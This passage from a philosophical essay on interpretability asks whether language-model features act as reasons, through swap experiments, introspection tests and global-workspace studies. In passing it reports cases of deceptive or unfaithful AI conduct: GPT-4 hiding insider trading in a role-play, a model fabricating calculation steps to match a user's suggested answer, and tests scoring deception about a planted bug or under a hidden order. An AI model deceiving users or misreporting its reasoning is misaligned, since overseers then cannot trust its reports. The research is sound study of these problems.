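Here s is the current situation, T(s, a) is the situation that move a leads to, and V is the inferred value of that resulting situation. E averages over the situations the model might be in, weighted by how likely each one is according to the probes. If the best move has an expected value of 2 and the model's move has one of 0.5, the gap is 1.5.

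The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without writing any reasoning first, and 0.268 after written reasoning. The gap was slightly larger (0.514 before reasoning and 0.288 after) on the 2,465 decisions for which every probe was correct, so mistaken beliefs don't seem to explain it. With reasoning, the probes' accuracy about the model's location fell from 34.8% to 13.1% on situations they had not seen in training. The model seems to have made better use of what it represented, even though its internal record of its location had become less precise.

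We should treat the size of the improvement with caution, because some of the fall in the gap may reflect a better fit between the inferred values and the later moves. The researchers inferred one set of values from moves made before reasoning and another from moves made afterwards. The first set predicted only 29.2% of new moves, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four directions, while the second predicted 45.2%.

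Three individual cases are easier to interpret. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then moved that way anyway. Given its goal of reaching the exit, it should have chosen another direction. People also push at doors they know are locked, so the model may still take walls into account at other times. But these cases show that finding a fact in a model's activity, or even getting the model to state it, is weak evidence that the fact affected a particular move.

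Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the moves directly. When they combined the prompt for one decision with written reasoning from another, the model gave the move that fitted the transplanted reasoning an average probability of about 60–67%, compared with 13–17% for the original move. Changes to internal activity had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random direction. Replacing all the activity at up to 12 tokens worked in 20.8% of cases. The researchers note that other changes might have worked better. Still, a model that reasons in writing may do much of the combining through the text, and a test confined to a single forward pass would miss this.

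### Changes that matter and changes that don't

A good consideration should also leave an action alone when it is irrelevant. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, includes this requirement in a test of agents with written records of reasons, memories, plans and constraints. In each trial, the agent picks one of six responses, such as option A, option B or a veto. Before the trial, the experimenter decides how a change to the records should affect the choice and hides this from the agent. The score is

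score = P(correct choice after a relevant change) − P(choice changes after an irrelevant one)

An agent would do badly on the first part if it always did the same thing, and on the second if it changed its mind at random.

The main experiment has 57,816 scored trials. Agents with the full records did better than agents that lacked the relevant record or gave highly random answers. In a stricter version with the open model Qwen2.5-32B, removing only the decisive record reduced average accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%. The measure was also useful in a more realistic task, in which six models had to find the file responsible for each of 300 software problems. Jia used various measures, including the models' confidence, to predict whether they would succeed. Adding the new score improved the predictions from an AUC of 0.873 to 0.935. (An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.)

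This design is useful, but its results provide little evidence about features because Jia changed text in the prompt, not internal activity. Jia explicitly makes no claim about agency or hidden mechanisms. In one part of the study, two models scored 100% when they saw only the decisive record, but that record contained the code for the correct action. A model could succeed by relaying the code, without combining a fact with a goal.

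When Jia replaced the record with one from a different event, gpt-5.4-mini followed it in 95.8% of cases. A short program that checked whether the record belonged to the current event reduced this error to 3.3%. Someone who treated the record as a reason would first want to know whether it was relevant to the decision. The models' actions depended on the decisive record, but apparently not on the information that should have determined whether to use it.

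### Whose reason is it?

Many philosophers would object that Jess has reasons but her neurons don't, and that a language model's features don't either. Drayson distinguishes personal-level descriptions, which attribute a mental state to a whole thinker, from subpersonal ones, which attribute content to a part. Critics say that subpersonal descriptions apply psychological terms to parts when those terms make sense only for the whole thinker. They also fear a regress, in which we explain a thinking person by thinking parts, and those parts by further thinking parts. Defenders answer that using psychological terms for a part isn't obviously wrong, and that the explanation can end with parts simple enough to describe without them.

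When we test the "Texas" feature, we are asking whether it carries one of the model's reasons, which doesn't imply that the feature has reasons of its own. Some philosophers would still reject the question. John McDowell and others think that explanations of what people do must meet standards of rationality and are independent of theories about mechanisms. If they are right, no experiment on features could show what a model's reasons are. Others, such as Patricia Churchland, would revise what we say about whole people to fit the best science of their parts.

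Inferential integration offers a middle position between these views. Jess's belief about her father and the state that registers the difference between her two retinal images are both in her head. We attribute the belief to Jess but the visual state only to her visual system, because only the belief can combine with most of what she thinks and wants. On this view, the belief can be Jess's without an inner self that owns it. Likewise, a feature's content would belong to the whole model to the extent that the model can combine that content with its goals and other information.

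In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that this is not enough. To be morally responsible, an agent must take on commitments, which requires states that mean something to the agent and the ability to recognise its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake, because its display means something only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks language models are in the same position. They compute probabilities for the next token and draw one at random, and randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an action.

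The last point is correct, but it applies only to the sampling step. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates a model's scores for possible tokens from the token it produces. If a model gives a true answer a much higher score than a false one, but sampling happens to produce the false one, that output is no evidence of which answer the model scored higher. Most of the swap experiments measured whether the highest-scoring answer changed, which happens before any sampling, and a model that always takes the highest-scoring token doesn't sample at all. So we can't use the difference between sampling and choosing to tell whether the process that produced the scores responded to reasons.

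Keshet also holds that even this process relies on statistical correlations and not on reasons. But training on correlations could produce a mechanism that responds to reasons, just as rewarding a rat can produce a state that represents a light. Keshet's better example is a model that outputs the claim that promises ought to be kept, later outputs a justification for breaking one, and cannot reconcile the two answers. This would be a failure of integration, which researchers can test for. Keshet replies to functionalists that the right organisation would not by itself make a system's states meaningful to it. Moral responsibility may require more than the right organisation, but small children act for reasons before we hold them responsible, so acting for a reason seems to require less than responsibility does.

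Other philosophers think commitment itself can be tested. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that a system can be committed to a norm if it has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards the corresponding goal. A system with this capacity changes how it thinks when its internal constraints change, so that it keeps making the best use of its resources. The strength of the commitment depends on which constraints make it fail. This standard resembles Ward's account of directive states, but it requires the system's thinking to vary as well as its behaviour.

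### Goals that come from the prompt

A model often gets its goal from the prompt. Shkolnikov compares such a model to someone who reads out a misleading script when told to. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. For example, when Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager, it traded on inside information and hid this from a fictional superior. The prompt supplied the role and the pressure to perform, so Shkolnikov denies that the experiment shows the model had a deceptive objective of its own.

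That seems right about where the goal came from, but a goal can come from someone else and still guide what a person does. An accountant whose employer asks her to reduce a tax bill treats the tax rules as reasons, even if she doesn't care about the bill. Unlike someone reading a script, she has to work out what the goal requires in circumstances nobody described to her. Shkolnikov allows that a model can work out new actions to suit a role. If we change the assigned goal and the facts, and those actions change as the new combination requires, the facts are serving as reasons relative to that goal.

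Role-play makes it harder to tell whose reason a feature represents. An actor improvising as a detective may notice a broken window and accuse the butler. The window is the detective's reason for the accusation, but the actor's reason is that it makes a good scene. A model might also represent a character's goals and beliefs in order to predict what the character would write. There is some evidence that models keep track of the difference. When Claude played a character other than itself, Gurnee and colleagues found words in the lens that marked the responses as fictional. Researchers could test whose goal a feature serves by removing the role and checking whether the goal still affects the model's choices.

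### Identifying the attitude

All these tests assume that we can tell a goal from a belief. Chalmers argues that interpretability research has mostly identified concepts, but that explaining what a system does requires propositional attitudes, such as believing a proposition, wanting it to be true or supposing it. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even once we know the proposition, we still need to know which attitude the model has towards it.

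Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which would list a system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain move would probably win, and then the goal of making that move. "Reason logging" would add links showing which earlier attitudes played a substantial part in forming later ones. The test with goals and facts checks one such link at a time.

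Existing methods are still far from this. Researchers usually have to decide in advance which proposition to look for, and they have studied belief and knowledge much more than goals. They have made more progress in identifying whole propositions. Feng and colleagues trained probes to find names and countries in a model's activity, and another probe to find which ones belonged together, so they could read out, for example, that Greg lives in Italy. This shows how a group of features could represent a fact, but not what attitude the model takes towards it.

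We can't identify the missing attitude from behaviour alone. "Hospital" appears twice in the table of Jess's errands. If we know only that she went there, we can't tell whether she wanted to see her father and believed he was there, or wanted to avoid him and believed he was at home. To infer either a model's goals or its beliefs from its actions, researchers have to make assumptions about the other. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* considers a method that classifies an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention if the state plays the functional role of exactly one of them. It argues that "ecological worries" undermine the use of interpretability tools for this purpose, even in standard cases.

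In the planned rhyme, the model might intend to end the line with "light", or it might only predict that the line will end that way. These can be hard to tell apart because, in a system trained to predict text, either could lead to "morning light". One test would be to force an awkward word into the middle of the line, so that the model can't reach "light" by the obvious route. If the feature is only a prediction, the model should switch to whatever ending the new words make likely, but if it works more like an intention, the model should at least sometimes find another way to reach "light".

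## Can the system report what the feature represents?

The fifth test is to ask the model what one of its features represents, much as we might ask Jess why she went to the hospital, and then check the answer against the feature. The check is essential because a model trained on many explanations can produce a plausible one regardless of what happened inside it.

### What a report can be about

When we ask Jess about her trip, she might tell us three things:

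- "My father is in hospital." This is about her father.
- "I believe that he is in hospital." This is about her own mind.
- "I drove there because he is in hospital." This is about why she acted.

A person can know what she believes and still be wrong about why she acted. In Davidson's example, you know that Charles is in pain and that you believe he is, but you may be wrong to say that you poisoned him out of mercy.

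We could ask Claude 3.5 Haiku which state Dallas is in, which state it had in mind when it answered "Austin", and why it gave that answer. Almost anyone would explain the answer with "Because Dallas is in Texas", so the model would probably do the same even if the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" had produced "Austin" by itself. The report is evidence about the "Texas" feature only if a different feature would have led to a different report.

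### Access and belief

Stich treats access as a mark of belief, alongside inferential integration. A normal, cooperative adult who believes that p will generally say that p when asked whether p, and can also say that she believes it. Toddlers can often agree that p before they can answer the question "Do you believe that?"

Access in this sense is a disposition, so a person can have it without speaking. A paralysed woman can't answer, but the thought still comes to her when she hears the question. Stich also allows for the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis, provided that some mechanism blocks the usual route from belief to speech. He is much more reluctant to count a state as a belief if nobody could ever report states of that kind.

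A question can also create the belief it seems to uncover. Asking a woman for her mother's maiden name brings to mind something she already believed. But Stich thinks that asking the men in Hess's experiment about the pupil sizes in the photographs starts a process that produces a new belief, perhaps with the help of the old subdoxastic state.

Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and the Jacobian lens showed no word for "adjective" anywhere in the passage. When they instead asked which part of speech would come next, the lens showed such words at three places in the passage, and the model answered "adjective". A correct report therefore doesn't show that the state it was based on existed before the question.

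### Is access enough?

In a 2019 piece about the book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, Declan Smithies argues that access alone separates beliefs from subdoxastic states. On this view, a person believes that p if she is disposed to judge that p when she considers the question, and a judgment is a conscious experience. Smithies starts from the standards we apply to each kind of state. A person with contradictory beliefs is to that extent irrational, but she is not irrational because a rule stored in her language system contradicts her theory of grammar.

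Smithies varies Stich's example about Chomsky to show that access explains this difference. Suppose a woman believes that if rule r is correct, Chomsky is mistaken. She is disposed to judge that r is correct but not to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. That seems irrational, so Smithies counts her representation of r as a belief even though it is isolated from her other beliefs. Suppose instead that she is disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken but not to judge that r is correct. That seems irrational too, and Smithies infers that this representation of r is not a belief, however well integrated it is.

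Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, replies that these examples leave out too much. Perhaps something is interfering with an inference that the first woman would otherwise draw, in which case her representation of r may be integrated. Or perhaps her mind is built so that she can't draw it. It is then unclear whether she is irrational, since rationality hardly requires inferences that people could draw only by rebuilding their minds. Smithies also appeals to patients with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse but draw few of the conclusions one would expect. Malmgren answers that the delusion probably comes from damage that interferes with inference in this way.

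If Smithies is right, a feature could carry a belief only in a system with conscious experiences, and none of the five tests would settle whether a language model has them. But the hidden-rule example seems to establish less than that. The woman can't defend her conclusion about Chomsky because she doesn't accept the premise it needs, but the rule's content may still have helped lead her to it. Malmgren is open to the idea that states outside our awareness can help to justify beliefs if they are sufficiently integrated with our other attitudes.

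Ned Block's notion of access does not depend on experience. In 1995 Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be in a state, from access consciousness. A state is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action, including speech. Neuroscientists were using people's reports to measure consciousness, and Block worried that they were measuring access while claiming to measure experience, according to Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long's commentary on the work of Gurnee and colleagues.

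Block's notion suits the question about reasons better than Smithies's does because it covers other uses besides speech. A monkey that can't speak might still have a content available for reasoning and action. In a creature that can talk, we would expect a content with those uses to be available for speech too, so a report can be evidence of them.

### How people misreport their reasons

People are often wrong about why they did something. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, people memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. That pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight sets of word pairs, memorising the pairs doubled the share of expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Almost everyone could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers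 by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

The people who had learned "ocean–moon" had access to it in Stich's sense, because they could report having learned it. They failed to report that it had influenced them. "Ocean–moon" was not their reason for saying "Tide", because it gave them nothing to say in favour of that answer. This is a human example of a state with content that the person can report but that is still only a causal step.

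Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people explain their behaviour by inferring what plausibly caused it. Outside observers tended to give the same explanations as the people themselves, which is hard to understand if the people were consulting private information.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated what they called choice blindness. They showed people photographs of pairs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Most people missed the switch and gave reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

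Gurnee and colleagues report an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that resembles this, although they designed it to study self-monitoring. They first asked the model to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its answer for it with the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option, and in all but one of the others it stopped. When they started its answer with a factual mistake, or with an option that plainly didn't suit the person it was choosing for, it almost always corrected itself or stopped.

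Unlike the experimenters with the photographs, Gurnee and colleagues could inspect their subject's internal states. Just after the forced choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, much more so than after any other forced opening. So the model had some internal sign of conflict, but its explanation did not mention it.

Still, people sometimes know their reasons. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, hold that genuine introspection is possible but largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. For example, someone who has just planned a route can usually say why she avoided the bridge.

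### Carrying the one

In a well-known case, a language model misreported how it did addition. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and traced the features behind its answer. One group of features computed the approximate total, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

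Nisbett and Wilson's explanation fits this case well. Text about addition often describes carrying digits, so an outside observer would give that account. The model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another, and nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method.

In a worse failure from the same study, the model had to work out the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't do, and a user had suggested an answer. Its written steps looked like a calculation, but it had worked backwards from the user's suggestion to find a step that would lead there. A reader would wrongly take the calculation to be the reason for the answer. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched what the features did.

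These cases show that we can't assume a model's account of its reasons is accurate, but they don't show that the features for addition were mere causal steps. A person who is quick at mental arithmetic may also describe the school method when asked how she got a sum, even though she worked out the last digit and the rough size separately.

### When a report counts as introspection

Jack Lindsey proposes four criteria for a genuine report of an internal state in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026):

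- **Accuracy.** The report describes the state correctly.
- **Grounding.** The report depends causally on the state, so that changing the state would change the report.
- **Internality.** This influence stays inside the model. A model that reads its own earlier output and infers what it must have been thinking does not meet the criterion.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the state as a state of its own, such as "a thought about love", and does not merely turn the thought of love into the word "love".

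The model's explanation that it added two numbers by carrying the one is inaccurate, because it computed the sum another way. The explanation "Because Dallas is in Texas" might be accurate but ungrounded, if the model would have given it even when its internal representation of Texas played no part in the answer.

In one test of grounding, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" stood out in the lens. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model named rugby. Across fourteen categories, the swap brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials, even though the researchers chose only new items that started outside the top ten.

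To find out which part of the model's activity was responsible, the researchers split each concept's representation into a J-space part and a remainder, as in the experiment on two-hop questions, and repeated the swaps with each part separately at the same strength. The J-space part typically held 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When the researchers kept the new concept from re-entering the J-space, the remainder's success rate fell to zero.

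In this experiment, naming a sport may not be much of a report, because the model had to name some sport and the swap may only have changed which one it was about to name. The other experiment partly avoids this problem. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity, and they started its reply with a claim to have detected one. Without interference, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". When they added the direction for "lightning" to its activity as it processed the user's message, the model named lightning instead. It did so only at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought, so the added direction was not simply forcing the model to say the word.

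Across 100 concepts, the model named the added concept in most trials. Adding only the J-space part of a concept worked almost as well as adding the pure lens direction. Adding the remainder rarely worked, even at several times the strength, and almost never worked when the researchers kept it from re-entering the J-space.

This is good evidence that the thought the model reports can depend on its earlier internal state. But the experiment doesn't show that the model noticed anything, because the researchers supplied its claim to have detected something. The answer "elephant" shows that the model would name a thought even if nobody had implanted one.

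### Noticing a change

An open-ended question is harder. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) asks a model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The model gets credit for identifying the thought only if it claims to have noticed one about the right word or a closely related concept.

Even so, a model might become more likely to say yes whenever its activity is disturbed, and someone still has to grade the answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed to avoid both problems. The model sees ten labelled words. The researchers either add a concept to the model's activity at one of the words or change nothing, and the text stays the same. The model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Its first token is its answer, so it can't infer the answer from what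 it has already written.

| Model | Right label after a change | "None" when nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the words. Guessing among ten labels would be right 10% of the time. Random directions of the same strength led to the right label in at most 7% of cases, so the models were not just detecting any large disturbance. However, the researchers used only concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials, and LLaMA's results were unstable. With one set of shuffled labels, it reported a change in 87% of runs without one.

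The study's main contribution is to identify two groups of attention heads that shape the model's answer. Zou and colleagues found that 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a change, while one or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which word it picks. When the researchers gave the gate heads activity from a change at one word and the router heads activity from a change at another, the model named the word from the router heads' activity in about 38–40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' activity in 3–5%. When they reset the gate heads to their normal activity, the model mostly answered "none", even if the router heads still had the information about the right word.

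A model may therefore fail to report what a feature represents either because it lacks that information or because something prevents the information from reaching its answer. Stich's exception for blocked beliefs would apply to the second case, so a missing report is weak evidence that the feature doesn't serve as a reason.

Zou and colleagues adopt Lindsey's four criteria. Their design meets the criterion of internality, and the comparisons with unchanged runs measure accuracy and grounding. They offer only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, which is that the gate heads can suppress a report even when information about the change's location is available. This shows an extra stage between the change and the answer. But a burglar alarm can have one circuit that controls whether it rings and another that displays the room number, without representing itself as having detected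 anything. The task also tests whether a model can locate a change, not whether it can identify the added concept, so it provides no direct evidence about whether a model could report "Texas".

### How much of the link is built in?

Using the J-space to study reports is partly circular, because Gurnee and colleagues chose its directions for their effect on what the model says. They accept that some connection between the directions and the reports follows "by construction", so the 88% for lens directions is not very surprising. The contrast between 59% and 5% is a little more informative, because the remainder could have influenced reports by a route that the averaged lens doesn't capture, but this contrast is also partly expected.

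The same objection does not apply to silent reasoning. The definition of the lens does not guarantee that a direction which makes a model more likely to say "spider" will also help it work out the number of legs. But the swap to "ant" showed that the direction does help, and other intermediate steps also affected answers mainly through their J-space part.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at every token over a range of layers. They kept the direction for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, because they wanted to disrupt its reasoning and not its output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model could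 write out its steps.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long caution in their commentary that the lens picks out directions with large effects on what comes later, so we might expect those directions to have wide influence for many unrelated reasons. They distinguish three claims: that a model has a set of accessible representations, that those representations form a unified stream in which earlier contents shape later ones, and that the stream has the full structure of a global workspace. They find strong evidence for the set but think the case for a stream needs more work. Membership of the set would be enough to show that "Texas" is accessible. But weighing considerations against each other requires them to interact, and a set alone might not allow that.

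Dehaene and Naccache hold that a conscious machine must make information globally available and monitor itself. They think the J-space clearly meets the first requirement and shows early signs of the second. One such sign comes from an experiment in which the model had to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It usually failed to keep the thought out of the J-space, and in 82% of trials the word "damn" appeared there too, compared with 30% before the model's training as an assistant. The word never appeared in the model's output, but it might represent the model's own failure. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious because they have not shown that the failure, rather than the instruction alone, produced the word.

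Even if a model correctly reports a content, the representation behind the report may not be the one that guided its behavior, as an experiment that grew out of Dehaene and Naccache's suggestions shows. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. It then had to name the country or, in another version, name any country except that one. Removing "France" from the later layers of the workspace made the model less likely to say "France" in both versions. Removing it from the early layers hardly affected the first task, but in the second, the model wrongly answered "France" about five times as often.

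### Practising reasons

If a model reasons with the same representations that it uses for speech, then changing what it would say about a situation should change what it does in that situation, even when nobody asks it to comment. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They collected ten thousand tasks, stopped each one at a random point, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers with a selection of ethical principles in its context. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to produce these answers, but did not train it on the actions themselves.

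The researchers tested the trained model on tasks where nobody interrupted it. In one set, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. In the other, the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. A grader scored each answer from 0 for openly admitting the deception to 1 for fully carrying it out. They then removed the directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training.

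| | Before training | After training | Before training, words removed | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the planted bug, removing these directions undid almost all of the improvement. On the hidden order, removing them made both versions of the model more deceptive, but the trained version was still much more honest than the other. The gap between them shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement there must have come from something else.

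The result for the planted bug is the best evidence that representations connected with giving reasons also guide silent action. Honesty may have become one of the model's reasons, but words such as "ethical" and "honestly" could instead have made the model more likely to confess in general, without being combined with the facts of the case. Researchers could test this with tasks in which honesty calls for something other than a confession.

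The training also makes it harder to use reports as evidence. The model wrote its reflections with someone else's principles at hand, so they were not reports of what had moved it. But practice in writing them helped bring its activity into line with them. Similarly, a person who has publicly given fairness as her reason can start to care about being fair. But training could equally teach a model to give better explanations without changing its methods, as seems to have happened with addition.

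### Evidence or requirement?

A follower of Anscombe would say that a feature serves as a reason only if the system can report what it represents. The human evidence makes this hard to accept if it means that anyone who acts for a reason must be able to say correctly what it was. People who are undecided about what to do often can't say why they acted, and monkeys and small children can't either, but we don't conclude that they acted for no reason.

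Stich's condition requires less, since people can agree that p while being wrong about their motives. If a system can speak, it seems reasonable to expect its considerations to meet this condition, allowing for blocked access and contents that are hard to put into words. But it would be odd to make this a strict requirement, because a consideration could guide what a system does before the system learns to talk about it.

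A report is good evidence when the feature controls it and the model can't infer the answer from the text. If researchers replaced the "Texas" feature with "California", let the model answer "Sacramento", and then asked which state it had in mind, it could infer "California" from its own answer. They could avoid this by asking whether the state containing Dallas borders Mexico, because the answer is "yes" for both states. They would then restore normal activity for everything that follows and ask which state the model had been thinking of. "California" would be strong evidence of a grounded report, since everything in the text points to Texas. "Texas" would be much harder to interpret, because the model could have lost access to the earlier activity or simply inferred the state from the word "Dallas", as anyone would.

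## What to conclude when the tests disagree

The same information can look like a reason in one task and a mere causal step in another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that changed the task while keeping the text the same.

### Writing Spanish and naming it

In the experiment on languages, described earlier, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens direction for a passage's language with the direction for another language. For a Spanish passage, the results were:

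| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap with "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

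Across the eight passages, the answers to the first four kinds of question changed in nearly every trial. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so we can't tell from its presence whether the model was using it.

When the model names an author, "Spanish" behaves like a consideration. The same swap from "Spanish" to "French" led to three different answers that all suit French, which would be hard to explain if the direction for "French" simply contained the answer. When the model continues the passage, "Spanish" is present but seems to have no effect on the output, so it isn't even a causal waypoint there. Some other state must keep the prose in Spanish, and that state may be a waypoint. The information that the passage is in Spanish may well have both roles, but probably through different states.

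The experiment leaves some doubt about this because the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question. The passage kept its original "Spanish" activity, which a model can draw on through its attention layers when it continues the text. Making the same swap throughout the passage would show whether the continuation depends on "Spanish" there.

The result for the inserted sentence is weaker evidence because the method exchanges two directions. If the swap turned Spanish into French and French into Spanish, the passage would still contain two languages and "yes" would still be the right answer. Gurnee and colleagues reason that a model relying on the swapped direction should have missed the change, since the swap made the main language match the French sentence, but this assumes that the French sentence was still represented as French.

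### Breaking a line and counting its characters

The other experiment used passages whose lines were all roughly the same width. To continue such a passage in the same format, a model needs some record of line length, and Dehaene and Naccache note that language models have been shown to keep one. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue the passage, to say how many characters a line contained, or to give the first letter of that number.

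In one example, no numbers appeared among the top words in the lens while the model was preparing to continue the text. Numbers appeared at twenty places in the prompt when the researchers asked for the length, and at even more when they asked for the first letter. The swap described earlier, from numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties, changed the answers to both questions, but the model still broke its lines in the same place. The pattern held across eleven passages, and the model did all three tasks correctly in nearly every trial before the swap.

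We can conclude less from the failed swap here than we could for Spanish. "Spanish" was in the lens during continuation, but the numbers weren't, and swapping two barely active directions changes almost nothing. The result shows that the line breaks don't depend on numbers in the J-space, but leaves open what would happen if someone found the record of length that the model does use and changed it from 46 to 65. If the lines then became longer, that record would pass the swap test, but it might still be a waypoint, since it might only determine where lines end.

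To give the first letter, the model must work out the length, turn it into a word and take the word's first letter. Training probably didn't build a special connection from line lengths to letters, so the length seems to be available for an unusual purpose. The question apparently leads the model to form a new representation of the length, much as Stich thought that asking the men about the photographs would lead them to form a new belief about the pupils.

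Another experiment in the study supports the idea that a model can represent one property in two ways. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. They measured how active the word "Python" was in the lens and how strongly a probe for Python code responded, with the probe's J-space part removed. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each. The instruction typically raised the lens measure by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its normal value. Text that had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations, sometimes without bringing the property's name into the lens. For example, a sentence in the past tense had a large effect on the probe for tense, but "past" remained far down the lens's list of words.

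So the representation in the J-space can follow what the model has been told to suppose, while the other follows the text. This resembles the difference between believing that a dot on your retina is displaced and having a visual system that registers it.

### Removing the J-space

If some tasks use the J-space and others don't, removing its contents should damage only some of the model's abilities. The removal described earlier, of the ten most active lens directions at each token, did just that. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on fourteen tasks, including these:

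| Little or no effect, even with the heaviest removal | Scores well below those of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Two-hop questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Answering trivia questions |
| Classifying sentiment | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

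The removal affected most next-word predictions on ordinary text much less than it affected answers to two-hop questions. The predictions that changed often depended on something the model had inferred from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species' name. The altered model still wrote a plausible but more generic next word.

Dehaene and Naccache describe a further experiment, still preliminary, in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, if "violin" comes first, "river" comes last. Removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

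These results support the claim that some tasks depend on the J-space much more than others. But removing ten directions at once is too crude to show which contents a task depends on, and a task that survives the removal may still use accessible representations. In their commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that the model's real workspace, if it has one, may include concepts that the lens misses because they have no single-token name.

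It is also hard to match the two columns with reasons and waypoints. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists simple factual recall among the things the model does without its J-space, yet the trivia scores fell sharply. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, although a person who picks option C usually has a reason. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a model's "automatic" processing as whatever doesn't depend on the J-space, but they accept that this only partly matches human automaticity. Even in people, automatic behaviour can have reasons. An experienced driver who brakes at a red light without thinking still brakes because the light is red.

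### Scoring the cases

The table below applies the five tests to the cases in these experiments and to Stich's examples of stored grammar and enlarged pupils. "Spanish" has two rows because the model uses it differently in different tasks.

| State and task | Swap | Combination | Many tasks | Goals and beliefs | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spider", in counting legs | Pass | Some evidence | Untested (swaps of other animals rarely worked) | Untested | Untested |
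| "Spanish", in naming an author | Pass | Some evidence | Pass | Untested | Pass |
| "Spanish", in continuing the passage | Fail | Untested | Pass, but in other tasks | Untested | Pass, but only when asked |
| Line length, in breaking lines | Untested in this experiment | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Stored grammar, in judging a sentence | Untested | Pass, on a common view in linguistics | Many sentences but one purpose | Fail | Fail |
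| Pupil size, in judging attractiveness | Untested | Untested | Untested | Probably fail | Fail for most of the men |

In these entries, the evidence that "spider" combines with other information comes mostly from the timing of the swaps. Nobody has shown that this particular direction works in questions about what spiders eat, for example. The model can report a line's length, but the report seems to come from the numbers that appear when someone asks, so it doesn't test whatever controls the line breaks. Hess changed the photographs, not the men's internal state, so the experiment wasn't a swap. The failures listed for stored grammar rest on Stich's thought experiment about Chomsky and on what speakers can ordinarily say.

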